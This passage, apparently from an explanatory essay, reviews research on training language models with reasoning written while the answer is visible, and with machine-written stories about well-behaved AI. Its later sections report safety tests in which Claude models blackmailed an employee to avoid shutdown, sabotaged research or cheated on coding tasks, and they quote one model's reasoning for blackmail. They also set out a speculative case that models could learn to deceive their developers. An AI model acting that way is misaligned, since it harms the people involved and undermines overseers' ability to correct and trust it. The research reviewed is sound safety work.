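Questions that the model kept getting wrong contributed nothing, so the researchers asked those again with the right option marked, a step they called "rationalization". In one worked example in the prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed the hint, so the text read as if the model had worked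 out the answer unaided.

Adding reasoning written with the correct answer given as a hint seemed to help. On commonsense questions, accuracy was 68.8% without this reasoning and 72.5% with it, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on answers alone. Only about a tenth of the training examples came from hints. On school mathematics, where hints supplied even fewer examples, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

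The filter checked only the final answer, and a model guessing at random among five options is right about one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found that some rationales for correct answers were on topic but gave no reason to believe the answer. In others, the model claimed that the question implied the answer but didn't explain why. The lesson at the end of the dam story, "Prudence pays", is similarly unsupported by the events.

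### Reasons with and without the answer in view

Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasons. Answer-visible generation draws reasons from P(R|Q,A), the probability of the reasons given both the question and the answer. A model that faces a new question has to draw them from P(R|Q). For a perfect predictor, Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(R|Q,A) = P(R|Q) × P(A|Q,R) ÷ P(A|Q)

A model that sees the answer is more likely to write reasons that tend to lead to it, which can be useful. Suppose a model tries a poor method on 90% of its attempts and a good method on the other 10%. The poor method works 10% of the time, and the good one works 90% of the time. Each method produces the right answer in 9% of all attempts, so half of the successful reasoning uses the good method. A model trained on that reasoning would learn to try the good method more often.

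In practice, a model that can see the answer may not reason anything like a model that solved the problem without it. It may write "clearly, the good method applies here" because it has seen the answer. Another model trained on that reasoning can learn to write "clearly" even when it hasn't seen the answer.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap. They took 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots and had a large model, Qwen3-Max, write and repeatedly improve an answer to each. They then gave the answers to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which wrote reasons for them.

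### Three measures of dependence on the answer

*Shared wording* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasons. It ignores common words such as "the" and any word that is already in the question, and it gives rarer words more weight:

shared wording = Σ weight(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) ÷ Σ weight(w) × count of w in A

If an answer has six such words with equal weights and two of them appear in the reasons, the score is one third.

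*Step-by-step dependence* is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next word of the reasons. The researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, H, which is 2 bits if four next words are equally likely and 1 bit if only two are:

step-by-step dependence = average of [H(next word | Q, R so far) − H(next word | Q, A, R so far)]

If the answer narrows four equally likely words to two, the drop at that point is 1 bit. The researchers measured the drop at five points in each text, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

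*Answer recoverability* is how far the reasons reveal the answer. Let b(Q) be the average number of bits per word that a model needs to predict the answer from the question, and b(Q,R) the number it needs when it has also read the reasons:

answer recoverability = [b(Q) − b(Q,R)] ÷ b(Q), limited to between 0 and 1

If the reasons reduce the figure from 2 bits to 1.5, the score is a quarter. This measure is the hardest to interpret, because good reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict. After reading about the four cows, a reader should find "unity is strength" easier to guess. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning will raise the score somewhat and treat only an unusually high score as a warning.

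### Why hiding the answer backfired

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues compared a plain request for reasons with one that included three instructions not to reveal or hint at the answer. They also tested a harsher version that threatened the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler", and a method in which the model wrote an abstract outline before the reasons.

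| Instruction to the model writing the reasons | Shared wording | Step-by-step dependence | Answer recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The researchers rescaled each measure, so these scores aren't percentages. A score of 0 is the level for reasons written without the answer, and 50 is roughly the middle of the four methods. This scale makes some differences look large. Before rescaling, reasons from the plain request removed 5.8% of the model's uncertainty about the answer, compared with 4.6% for those from the outline method.

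Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the wording its reasoning shared with the answer but increased the reasoning's step-by-step dependence on it. An editor who checked only for leaked words would have thought the instruction was working.

Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. A model likewise has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it. They present this as a hypothesis and leave it to later work to test, for example by measuring whether the model attends more to the answer when told to hide it.

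Step-by-step dependence could also rise just because the text withholds the answer, even if the model does no more reasoning about the answer than before. If the reasons state the answer halfway through, anyone reading the second half already knows it, so seeing it separately adds little. If the reasons never state it, seeing it separately helps predict the next word all the way to the end.

The rise was also much smaller, from 49.6 to 50.8, when the researchers repeated the analysis with another model, Qwen3-8B. An earlier version of the study used a measure based on uncertainty, which also seemed to show that hiding the answer backfired. The difference disappeared after a recalibration, and the researchers dropped that measure, partly because it was sensitive to text length. The results show fairly clearly that the instruction doesn't remove the answer's influence, but less clearly that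 it makes the influence stronger.

### An outline without the answer

In the outline method, the model first writes a numbered plan. Each line has one of eight labels, such as "retrieval", "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack", and a short description of what to do. The description shouldn't include the result, so "calculate the ratio" is allowed but "calculate 0.5" is not. The model then follows the plan to write the full reasoning.

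For the dam story, such a plan might be to establish what the farmer did, find out what threatened the harvest, and check whether the farmer's conduct made any difference. It doesn't reveal whether the lesson will be about prudence or luck. The last step would also show that "prudence pays" is unsupported, although Peng and colleagues didn't try the method on stories.

The outline reduced all three measures, and step-by-step dependence fell the most, from 47.5 to 33.3. The reasons were only slightly shorter than those from the plain request, and that difference can't explain the drop. They also stayed on topic. A judge model found that 98.9% still pointed toward the same kind of answer, compared with 99.6% for the plain request.

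The model can still see the answer while it writes both the outline and the reasons, so the method reduces the answer's influence but does not remove it. In a more direct test, the researchers kept the question, swapped in a different answer and had the model write new reasons. On a scale where 1 would mean that no important words stayed the same, the reasons changed by 0.90 with the plain request and 0.86 with the outline, a modest improvement. Some of the change in wording would happen even with the same answer, because a model rarely writes the same text twice.

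### What the students learned

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned several student models on 100,000 questions, along with reasons that a much larger model wrote with the answers visible. They also tested a trained outline method, in which they first fine-tuned the large model to write good outlines and reasons, then trained the students on its work.

Two of the tests differed from the training questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

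| Training | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, science | Qwen3-32B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Plain request | 33.3 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 60.6 |
| Hide the answer | 35.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 33.3 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 |
| Outline | 40.0 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| Trained outline | 44.2 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

After ordinary training on reasoning written with the answer visible, Qwen3-8B solved fewer than half as many competition problems as before. Peng and colleagues call this the most striking evidence that models learn harmful habits from such reasoning. The trained outline method recovered about 30% of the loss, or roughly three more problems out of 30.

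Rationalization can't explain the whole fall, because the training data contained no mathematics comparable to the competition problems. Fine-tuning on 100,000 mostly everyday questions might make a model worse at mathematics no matter how the reasons were written. The missing control is a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same questions, with reasons written without access to the answers, and then tested on AIME.

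The differences between the answer-visible methods are better evidence, since those students trained on the same questions and answers. But the outline alone gave Qwen3-32B no advantage over the plain request on AIME. The trained outline method also differed in more than the outline, because the large model had first learned from reasoning written by Qwen3-Max. According to the paper's formulas, students in that version still receive the answer as an input while they learn to write the outline and the reasons.

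The study does compare answer-visible reasons with ordinary forward reasoning, but on a different test, ArenaHard, in which a judge model compares responses to difficult questions from real users. With 16,000 training questions, students trained on ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, and those trained on reasons from the plain request scored 44.0. A repeat with another model, Kimi 2.5, gave 37.8 and 35.4. If answer-visible reasons were as harmful as the AIME result suggests, one might expect a larger gap than 1.2 or 2.4 points. Peng and colleagues reply that open-ended questions are more forgiving, because a student can give a different answer that is still acceptable.

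In the same comparison, students trained on the outline method scored 48.2, three points more than students trained on ordinary reasoning, even though ordinary reasoning is written without the answer and so can't depend on it. Something besides dependence on the answer must therefore affect the scores. The outlines may produce better-organized text, and the answers that Qwen3-Max had polished over several rounds may have been better than those from a single attempt.

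### The same test with mathematics in the training data

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing control in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct responses to mathematics problems. One copy trained on responses the model had written unaided, and another on responses it had written with a full worked solution in view.

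The original model scored 37.9% on AIME 2025. The copy trained on unaided responses scored 40.0%, and the copy trained on guided ones scored 12.7%. On an easier set of 500 problems, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, in the same order. Both copies had trained on mathematics and on correct answers, so a lack of mathematics can't explain why the guided copy's scores fell.

Response length might explain this result, though. The guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the unaided ones about 12,000. A model that learns to write a sixth as much will probably do worse on problems that need long calculations. The same objection applies to Peng and colleagues' result, because the reasons they measured averaged fewer than 400 tokens, while Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode normally writes even more than Kim and colleagues' model.

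The guided responses also expressed far less doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" about 180 times per response when it worked unaided and about 9 times when it could see the full solution. To test whether the loss of doubt does harm by itself, the researchers trained the model without showing it solutions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing ten such words. The responses became shorter. Scores also fell, but less than in training guided by solutions.

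The effect depended heavily on how much of the solution the model saw. When the researchers removed the long working and left only the short final write-up, the model still wrote about 12,000 tokens and expressed doubt roughly 160 times. Seeing where a solution ends up may therefore do much less damage than seeing every step. For a writer of fables, knowing only the moral is closer to seeing where the solution ends up, while also having a detailed plot is closer to seeing every step.

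Asking the model to express doubt doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) gave a large model exam questions with the correct answers. They asked it to write as if it were solving each question from scratch, with natural uncertainty and self-correction, and not to imply that it had been given the answer. Three small models trained on these explanations did worse than models trained on reasoning written without the answers, even though some of that reasoning was wrong.

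The researchers had more success when they used the answer only to repair mistakes. In their example, the original reasoning multiplies the sides of a 3-by-2 rectangle and gives a perimeter of 6. The repair keeps that text, notes that the product is the area, and adds the four sides to get 10. Average accuracy was 52.5% with repairs and 51.6% without, but the gain disappeared when the small models had less room to reason. STaR also used hints only for questions the model had failed. Showing the answer for a minority of difficult cases may be fairly safe, even if showing it every time is not.

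### When answer-visible reasons work well

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, got good results while showing the answer every time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the teacher, to explain given solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Its reward had two parts:

reward = how well a student predicts the solution after reading the explanation − λ × how much the teacher's next-word probabilities differ from the student's

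λ sets the balance between the parts of the reward. The teacher sees the solution and the student doesn't, so subtracting the difference directly penalizes the gap between P(R|Q,A) and P(R|Q). This penalty requires each step to be one that a reader who knows only the question could plausibly expect. Without it, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution.

The researchers trained some students on these explanations and others on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, for the same 17,000 problems. Students averaged 39.2% over three tests before training, 49.5% after training on the small teacher's explanations, and 46.6% after training on the edited DeepSeek-R1 reasoning. The researchers also sorted explanations by reward and trained 16 students on different ranks. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better.

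A writer who knows the answer can still produce useful reasons. The student models' skill before training may also matter. Cetin and colleagues' smaller students had solved only 10% of an earlier year's AIME problems before training, and GPT-J was weaker still, so they had little skill to lose, whereas Qwen3-8B had solved 70%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by training weak and strong models on the same reasons, written with the answer in view.

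The method also extends to creative and other open-ended writing. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts with a good finished text and works backward to a plan that might have produced it. It revises the plan repeatedly, guided by how predictable the plan makes the known text. This measure is close to answer recoverability, which Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign when it is high. Both views can be right, because a plan can make an ending much easier to predict either by explaining it or by copying it. In the dam story, a plan that says "the flood will miss the farm by chance" explains the ending, while a plan that quotes the last line copies it.

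### What the students' own explanations might be like

Peng and colleagues also had two judge models read the reasons for 500 questions. Both judges rated the trained outline method's reasons best at standing on their own and least driven by the answer. But the judges rated only reasons written for training. The researchers did not measure whether the student models' own explanations became less faithful, and a lower score on a mathematics test does not show whether they did.

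A student might learn to settle on an answer early and then defend it, which would be post-hoc rationalization. Or it might learn to write confident steps without checking them and accept whatever answer they lead to, in which case it would reason badly but explain itself faithfully. Either student would do worse on AIME. Lanham and colleagues' test of cutting the reasoning short would help tell the two apart, because a student that settled early would often give the same final answer even when its reasoning was cut off before the steps justified it.

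Writing a fable to fit a lesson chosen in advance is a separate problem from giving it a lesson that the events don't support. If every story was written to fit its lesson, comparing a model trained on supported lessons with one trained on unsupported lessons would show the effect of poor fit, but both models might have learned to write toward a conclusion fixed in advance. Measuring that would require training another copy of the model on stories whose lessons someone drew only after reading the events.

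## What has training on stories about good conduct shown?

AI developers already train models on stories written to fit a lesson chosen in advance, usually about how an AI should behave. Several experiments of this kind appeared in 2026, with conflicting results. None was designed to study lessons that a story's events don't support, but some come close to separating the reasons in a text from the actions it describes.

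### Anthropic's stories about a well-behaved AI

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its Claude models to stop misbehaving in a set of tests. In one test, a model that handles an organization's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

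The researchers suspected that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on people. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the model had learned from fiction what to expect of an AI, training it on different fiction might change that expectation.

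They generated this fiction with a base model, which has had no chat training. The prompt contained Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. It then introduced a story about a superintelligent AI, specified the length and title, and included a note that the AI in the story embodies the constitution. The base model wrote the rest. The lesson was therefore set before the story was written, and the prompt put no conditions on the plot.

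The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved much less than a model trained only on the chats, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests.

Another set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, focused on the AI's state of mind. Many were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, in which the AI set limits, kept calm or dealt with self-criticism. The narrator often reported the AI's thoughts as an inner monologue.

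Kutasov and colleagues wanted the stories to show the reasons for an action as well as the action. The same good conduct can come from many motives, and a narrator can state which one applies. An AI that doesn't blackmail Kyle might respect his privacy, or it might expect to get caught, and a model that learned the second motive could behave badly when detection seemed unlikely.

Adding the 12,000 stories to a set of other documents about the constitution reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If the rate without the stories were 30%, adding them would reduce it to between 10% and 23%. In the best result reported for this kind of training, a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. That figure is for the whole mixture, which also included machine-written blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution.

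Blackmail also kept falling as the researchers enlarged the document set, up to 350 million tokens, so part of the stories' effect may come from having more text. More importantly, they report no stories with the inner monologue removed. They say they are unsure what the stories need to work, and that any stories in which an AI is kind and ethical might be enough. So it isn't known whether the narrated reasons matter, let alone whether they have to fit the plot.

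Their quality checks didn't address this either. For one document set, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote each text to bring it closer to the constitution, and a final step scored the texts for consistency with it. A story in which the AI behaves well could pass both steps even if its closing lesson were unrelated to its events.

### The same conduct with better reasons

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from training on chats. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of temptations similar to those in the tests. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted. The average rate of misconduct across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

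The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt and collected new responses. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only responses in which the assistant resisted. These responses contained more discussion of ethics, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut each set to 8,000 examples.

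The researchers also built a set in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why more people should be involved in the decision, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude rewrote every response in the set using the relevant part of the constitution.

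| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' questions | – | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

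The advice set worked as well as a set 28 times its size, even though it looked much less like the tests. Without the final rewrite, training on the advice set was hardly better than no training. But that rewrite could change the advice and the tone as well as the reasons, so we can't tell from the difference between 19% and 1% which of them mattered.

The comparison between 15% and 3% is cleaner, because the assistant resisted temptation in every response in both sets. Kutasov and colleagues print one excerpt from each. In the excerpt written without the added instruction, an AI that inspects ships is competing with a rival system that skips safety checks. Nearly everything the AI says before its conclusion supports sabotaging the rival. It lists the accidents the rival has caused, predicts more if the rival wins, and says that safety must come first. It then declines to sabotage the rival,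 because doing so would compromise its own integrity.

In the excerpt written with the instruction, another AI has a chance to alter performance data. It reasons that this would falsify records and break the rules, and its decision to raise its complaint through proper channels follows from those reasons.

If these excerpts are typical, the two sets differed in how well the conclusion fitted the reasons, as well as in how much they said about ethics. The second set's larger effect would then be some evidence that fit matters. But two excerpts can't establish that, and the researchers didn't measure fit. They also didn't include a set in which the assistant gave equally long and thoughtful reasons from a different dilemma. That control would be useful because, in the maze experiments, small models sometimes did as well with another maze's trace as with the right one.

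### Five thousand novels and forty thousand angels

A project called Hyperstition tried to improve models with fiction on a much larger scale. Aaron's *Silicon Morality Plays* presents the project's first collection, which contains 5,000 machine-written novels. Most retell existing plots with a helpful AI added. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has an AI companion who never turns evil. The project borrowed plots because models plan them poorly. According to Aaron, models lose track of which threads a story has opened and which it has resolved.

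Borrowing a plot makes a story more coherent, but it may weaken the connection between the events and the lesson. Twain's plot works without an AI, so an AI companion added to it may not affect the outcome. A reader could finish the novel with no reason to think the companion's good conduct mattered.

The second collection has 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. Their heroes are angelic beings devoted to humanity, and each story was meant to model three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The prompts also specified a setting, such as ancient Egypt or the Great Depression, a form, such as a folk tale or a journal, and the angel's role. They included some random words and a stock plot device as well. This is a more detailed version of the method used for the three million fables, and it has the same risk of combining principles with plots that don't suit them.

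Some principles were also hard to turn into plots. For the principle against racism, the obvious antagonist was a very racist man, and for the one about avoiding the end of the world, it was a "Doctor Apocalypse". The project got around this problem only some of the time.

Geodesic, a research group, tested both collections. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. In their main experiment, about 1% of the training text was machine-written documents about AIs that faced similar choices and acted well. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and plot summaries, and each also explained why the AI had avoided the bad action. These documents reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions drawn from a textbook,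 for which the researchers had generated no documents, they fell from 40% to 6%.

Both models trained on fiction chose badly far more often than models trained on the documents, and Tice and colleagues call the results for stories negative. They added the fiction during midtraining, a late stage of a model's initial training that uses higher-quality text. One model received 5,219 items of the rewritten fiction, and the other received 28,872 of the angel stories. In the angel stories, a newly invented symbol stood for the angels, and the test prompt identified the model as one of them.

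Models trained on the angel stories did somewhat better than a model trained on ordinary text. That comparison overstates the stories' effect, because the researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from the story models' training text, and that alone reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%.

Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons why the documents worked better than the stories. The documents resembled the test questions, while the stories mostly described situations with lower stakes. The documents were also almost entirely about the AI's behavior, whereas a long story includes a lot of scenery, plot and other characters. In many of the stories, the good character wasn't the main character.

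Hyperstition tentatively concluded that fiction works less well than dense, repetitive statements that the angels are always good and that the model is one of them. Geodesic's experiment doesn't quite test this, because the successful documents were about AIs, not angels. Tice and colleagues say the useful comparison would be documents about the angels, produced in the same way as their main set. The fiction could also have done poorly because the angels' conduct was only weakly connected to the plots, but nobody has checked this.

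Anthropic's success with stories doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its models were much more capable, its stories gave more space to the AI's own decisions and thoughts, and it mixed the larger set with documents about the constitution. Any of these could explain the difference.

### When documents about bad conduct help too

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of Geodesic's documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that acted well, another on the same number about AIs that acted badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to solve math and coding problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. None received safety training, because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

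On Geodesic's multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in Geodesic's study. On seven other tests in chat form, the copy trained on good conduct and the copy trained on bad conduct mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. The good-conduct copy did better on a blackmail test, but the bad-conduct copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models carried out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

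OpenAI suggests that documents about good and bad AI conduct may both make the topic of AI misconduct more salient to the model. Reading about an AI that conceals a security flaw might then help almost as much as reading about one that reports it. This is a hypothesis, and OpenAI says it has no good explanation for some of the results. It also tried only one type of document, and 340 million tokens for each copy may not have been enough.

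Both kinds of documents described an AI's choice and the reasons for it. The experiment varied the choice, but not whether the reasons suited it. Still, if documents with opposite messages can produce nearly the same behavior, stories with fitting and ill-fitting lessons might too, even if they teach models very different things about giving reasons. A test of fables that measures only conduct could miss that difference.

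The company had more success when it trained conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behavior in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

### Commentary on a text, and narration around a dialogue

Two other experiments changed the commentary in a text more precisely. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted something like a fable's moral into about 10% of the documents used to train a model from scratch. Another model read each of these documents up to a random point, then wrote a first-person reflection on it in light of a constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens.

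After chat training in the same voice, a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen these reflections from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than one that had seen none. Most of that advantage disappeared when the chat training used a different style.

The researchers also used a smaller model to test variations. When they replaced the reflections with summaries of the document, the model did little better on questions about the constitution than one trained without reflections. Moving the reflections to the end of the document, where a fable has its moral, clearly lowered scores on the same questions but slightly improved the model's choices in the dilemmas.

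A summary is closely tied to its document, so relevance to the text is evidently not enough to teach values. Attaching good reflections to the wrong documents would better test whether reflections need to fit their documents, but none of the main comparisons by Minder and colleagues does this.

The spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting* kept the dialogue fixed and changed only the narration. In every story, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets or a personal crisis, and only the helper's body language suggests which kind of task they prefer. The researchers removed stories in which the narrator stated the preference outright.

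When models could choose between the two kinds of task, they chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after training on stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories about helpers who didn't, and 43% after stories with neutral narration. Models can evidently learn something from narration that they don't learn from a character's words and advice, which makes Anthropic's theory about inner monologues more plausible.

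In these stories, the helper's words don't match its body language. When a helper who dislikes spreadsheets is asked about them, its hands freeze over the keyboard, but it replies "Absolutely" and gives sound advice. The models picked up the reluctance and not the enthusiasm. But the experiment varied an attitude, not a reason or a lesson, and it didn't test how the models explained their choices. For example, a model that chose a Sudoku because of a character's body language in a training story might well say that it enjoys logic.

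### Could these texts backfire?

One argument, which its proponent calls speculative, is that training on such documents could make more capable models less trustworthy. Machines wrote the documents, and nothing else in the training data refers to them. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text and why, so a capable one might recognize these as fabrications. It would also know about developers' efforts to control AI and about stories like *The Matrix*, in which the hero rebels against the makers of a false world. If it saw itself as that hero, it might learn to distrust its developers and deceive them.

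The argument depends on models treating fabricated text differently. Its proponent cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found signs that models learn how reliable a kind of document is and weight its contents accordingly. Critics cite the experiments by Slocum and colleagues on false claims, such as the one about baking cakes, in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference. The proponent replies that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in Geodesic's collection, and that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge of the world were still fragile.

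The models trained in *Story Imprinting* shifted toward the moral views of characters who owned a Yale sweatshirt or a similar object, and away from the views of otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities. When the prestigious characters cared most about future generations, the models gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time, compared with 21.1% when those characters cared most about people alive today. The researchers doubt that the models were simply deferring to a prestigious source, and suggest that the models represent the assistant as similar to such people.

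Another reply is that a model has no clear sense of its own situation early in training, when it reads the documents. It would have to remember them later and tell them apart from all the other machine-written text it had seen. The proponent thinks the model might not need detailed memories, because it could have stored fabricated and genuine texts differently from the start.

The most practical reply is that developers can avoid deceiving the model by labeling the texts as fiction written to give it a good start, which the proponent supports. The danger is also smaller for openly fictional stories, like Anthropic's, than for invented news reports. The angel stories are a harder case, because the prompt used with them tells the model it is something it isn't. Hyperstition's organizer has warned that doing this with models in public use would risk confusion.

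Nobody has shown that any of this happens. If it did, lessons that don't fit their stories would probably make it worse. Such a lesson is a sign that the writer cared more about delivering a message than about the story, and a capable model could detect that as easily as a careful reader could.

### Good conduct and honest explanations

A model can behave better without explaining itself more faithfully. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude blackmailed people, but not whether its explanations described the actual causes of its decisions. The reasoning they describe in their chat data is the explanation that a user can read. They had switched off the longer reasoning that Claude can write before it replies.

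The paper includes two explanations from the blackmail test. Before the advice training, a model writes that a shutdown would end its ability to serve its goal, and that using Kyle's affair is the most effective way to prevent it. After the training, a model considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision.

The first explanation could still be the more faithful one, since that model may have chosen blackmail for exactly the reason it gave. The second model may have ruled out blackmail before it began writing, then produced the kind of careful discussion that its training had rewarded. Or the discussion may have led to the decision, as the researchers hope. We can't tell which from the texts, and we would expect a lower rate of blackmail in either case. One way to find out would be to cut the discussion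 short, as Lanham and colleagues did.

The method for getting better reasons also has something in common with answer-visible generation. In the excerpt about performance data, the AI says that it is "explicitly opposed to deception". Its prompt had told it to be deeply opposed to deception, so the statement referred to something that was influencing the response. The researchers then deleted that instruction, so in the training data the assistant asserts a commitment whose source is missing. Similarly, Zelikman and colleagues kept STaR's rationales but removed the hint used to generate them.

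The trained model may still be faithful. The training is meant to give the model that commitment, and if it succeeds, the model will be accurate when it cites the commitment. If it succeeds only partly, the model may have learned to cite a commitment that has little effect on its choices.

One result suggests that this kind of training can leave such a gap. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a later public model. When the two answers conflict, at least one is a poor guide to what the model will do.

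### Does the plot have to earn the reasons?

A character can have a good reason for an action that turns out to make no difference. Suppose an AI adviser urges a farmer to mend a dam because it thinks that a flood could destroy the crop and that a good adviser gives warnings even when they are unwelcome. The farmer ignores the advice, the flood hits only the far side of the valley, and the harvest is good.

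The narrator might conclude that an adviser should speak up about a danger even if nobody wants to hear it. The story supports that lesson fairly well, because the adviser's thoughts are part of the events and show why the warning was right given what anyone knew at the time. If the narrator concludes instead that people who ignore good advice regret it, the events contradict the lesson. The adviser's thoughts are the same in both versions, so they don't resolve the contradiction.

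A developer will often want stories like the first, because a model should be honest even when honesty leaves it worse off. If good conduct is always rewarded in the stories, the model could learn to be good only when it expects a reward. When good conduct isn't rewarded, the model has to learn most of the lesson from the narrator's reasons rather than the outcome. A problem arises when the narrator claims a reward that never happened in the story.

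Anthropic's results don't show whether a model learns differently when a story's stated lesson doesn't follow from its events. The model may learn from a narrated reason because the reason explains the story's events, in which case badly matched reasons should work less well. Or it may absorb the reason as a plain statement about how a good AI thinks, and the plot may matter little. Hyperstition's impression that blunt repetition works better than fiction fits the second possibility better, and so does the success of Geodesic's documents.

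Researchers could test whether the fit between actions and reasons matters by swapping the narrated reasons in Anthropic's stories. An AI that refuses to read a user's private messages might reflect that tired people make mistakes, while one that tells an exhausted surgeon to rest might reflect on privacy. Every action and reason would still be admirable. If training on these stories reduced misconduct as much as training on the originals did, the fit would not matter for conduct. It might still matter for how the model explains its actions, because the model would have read thousands of stories in which an AI did the right thing and then gave an unrelated reason.

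## How can a story be checked against its lesson?

Unlike a researcher who swaps the reasons in a set of stories, a developer with three million finished fables doesn't already know which morals don't fit. If a person took one minute to read each fable and judge its moral, the whole collection would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Models therefore have to do most of the checking, and people can review only a sample.

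### Entailment models and their three verdicts

The most direct tool is an entailment model, which compares two texts and gives the second one of three labels. Under the standard definitions, which *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) uses, the second text is *entailed* if it is definitely correct given the first, *contradicted* if it is definitely incorrect, and *neutral* otherwise.

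Suppose the dam story ended with "the careless never prosper". One careless farmer does prosper, and a single counterexample refutes a rule that allows no exceptions, so an entailment model should label the lesson contradicted. "Prudence pays" is harder to label because it is a loose generalization. An editor can get a clearer label by turning it into a claim about the story, such as "the farmer did well by being prudent", which the events contradict.

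Good lessons are harder for these models. "Unity is strength" is neutral after the story of the four cows because the story supports it without proving it. "Be kind to strangers" is also neutral after the dam story, so a neutral verdict doesn't distinguish a good lesson from an irrelevant one.

"Luck can spare the careless" should do better, since one case is enough to show that something can happen. But a reader has to infer that the farmer was careless and lucky, because the story doesn't state either. Havaldar and colleagues call such a statement an implied entailment. They fine-tuned copies of one model on four standard datasets, then tested them on new statements. The copies recognized 91–98% of the explicit entailments, but three recognized only 50–53% of the implied ones, and the fourth recognized 71%. A model like this would often label "luck can spare the careless" neutral.

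Training an entailment model on more implied statements helps, but the ones the researchers collected are mostly about particular people, such as how a woman feels about her noisy neighbor. A fable's lesson also has to generalize. An editor can therefore use an entailment model as a quick first pass to find contradictions, but shouldn't discard every story it labels neutral.

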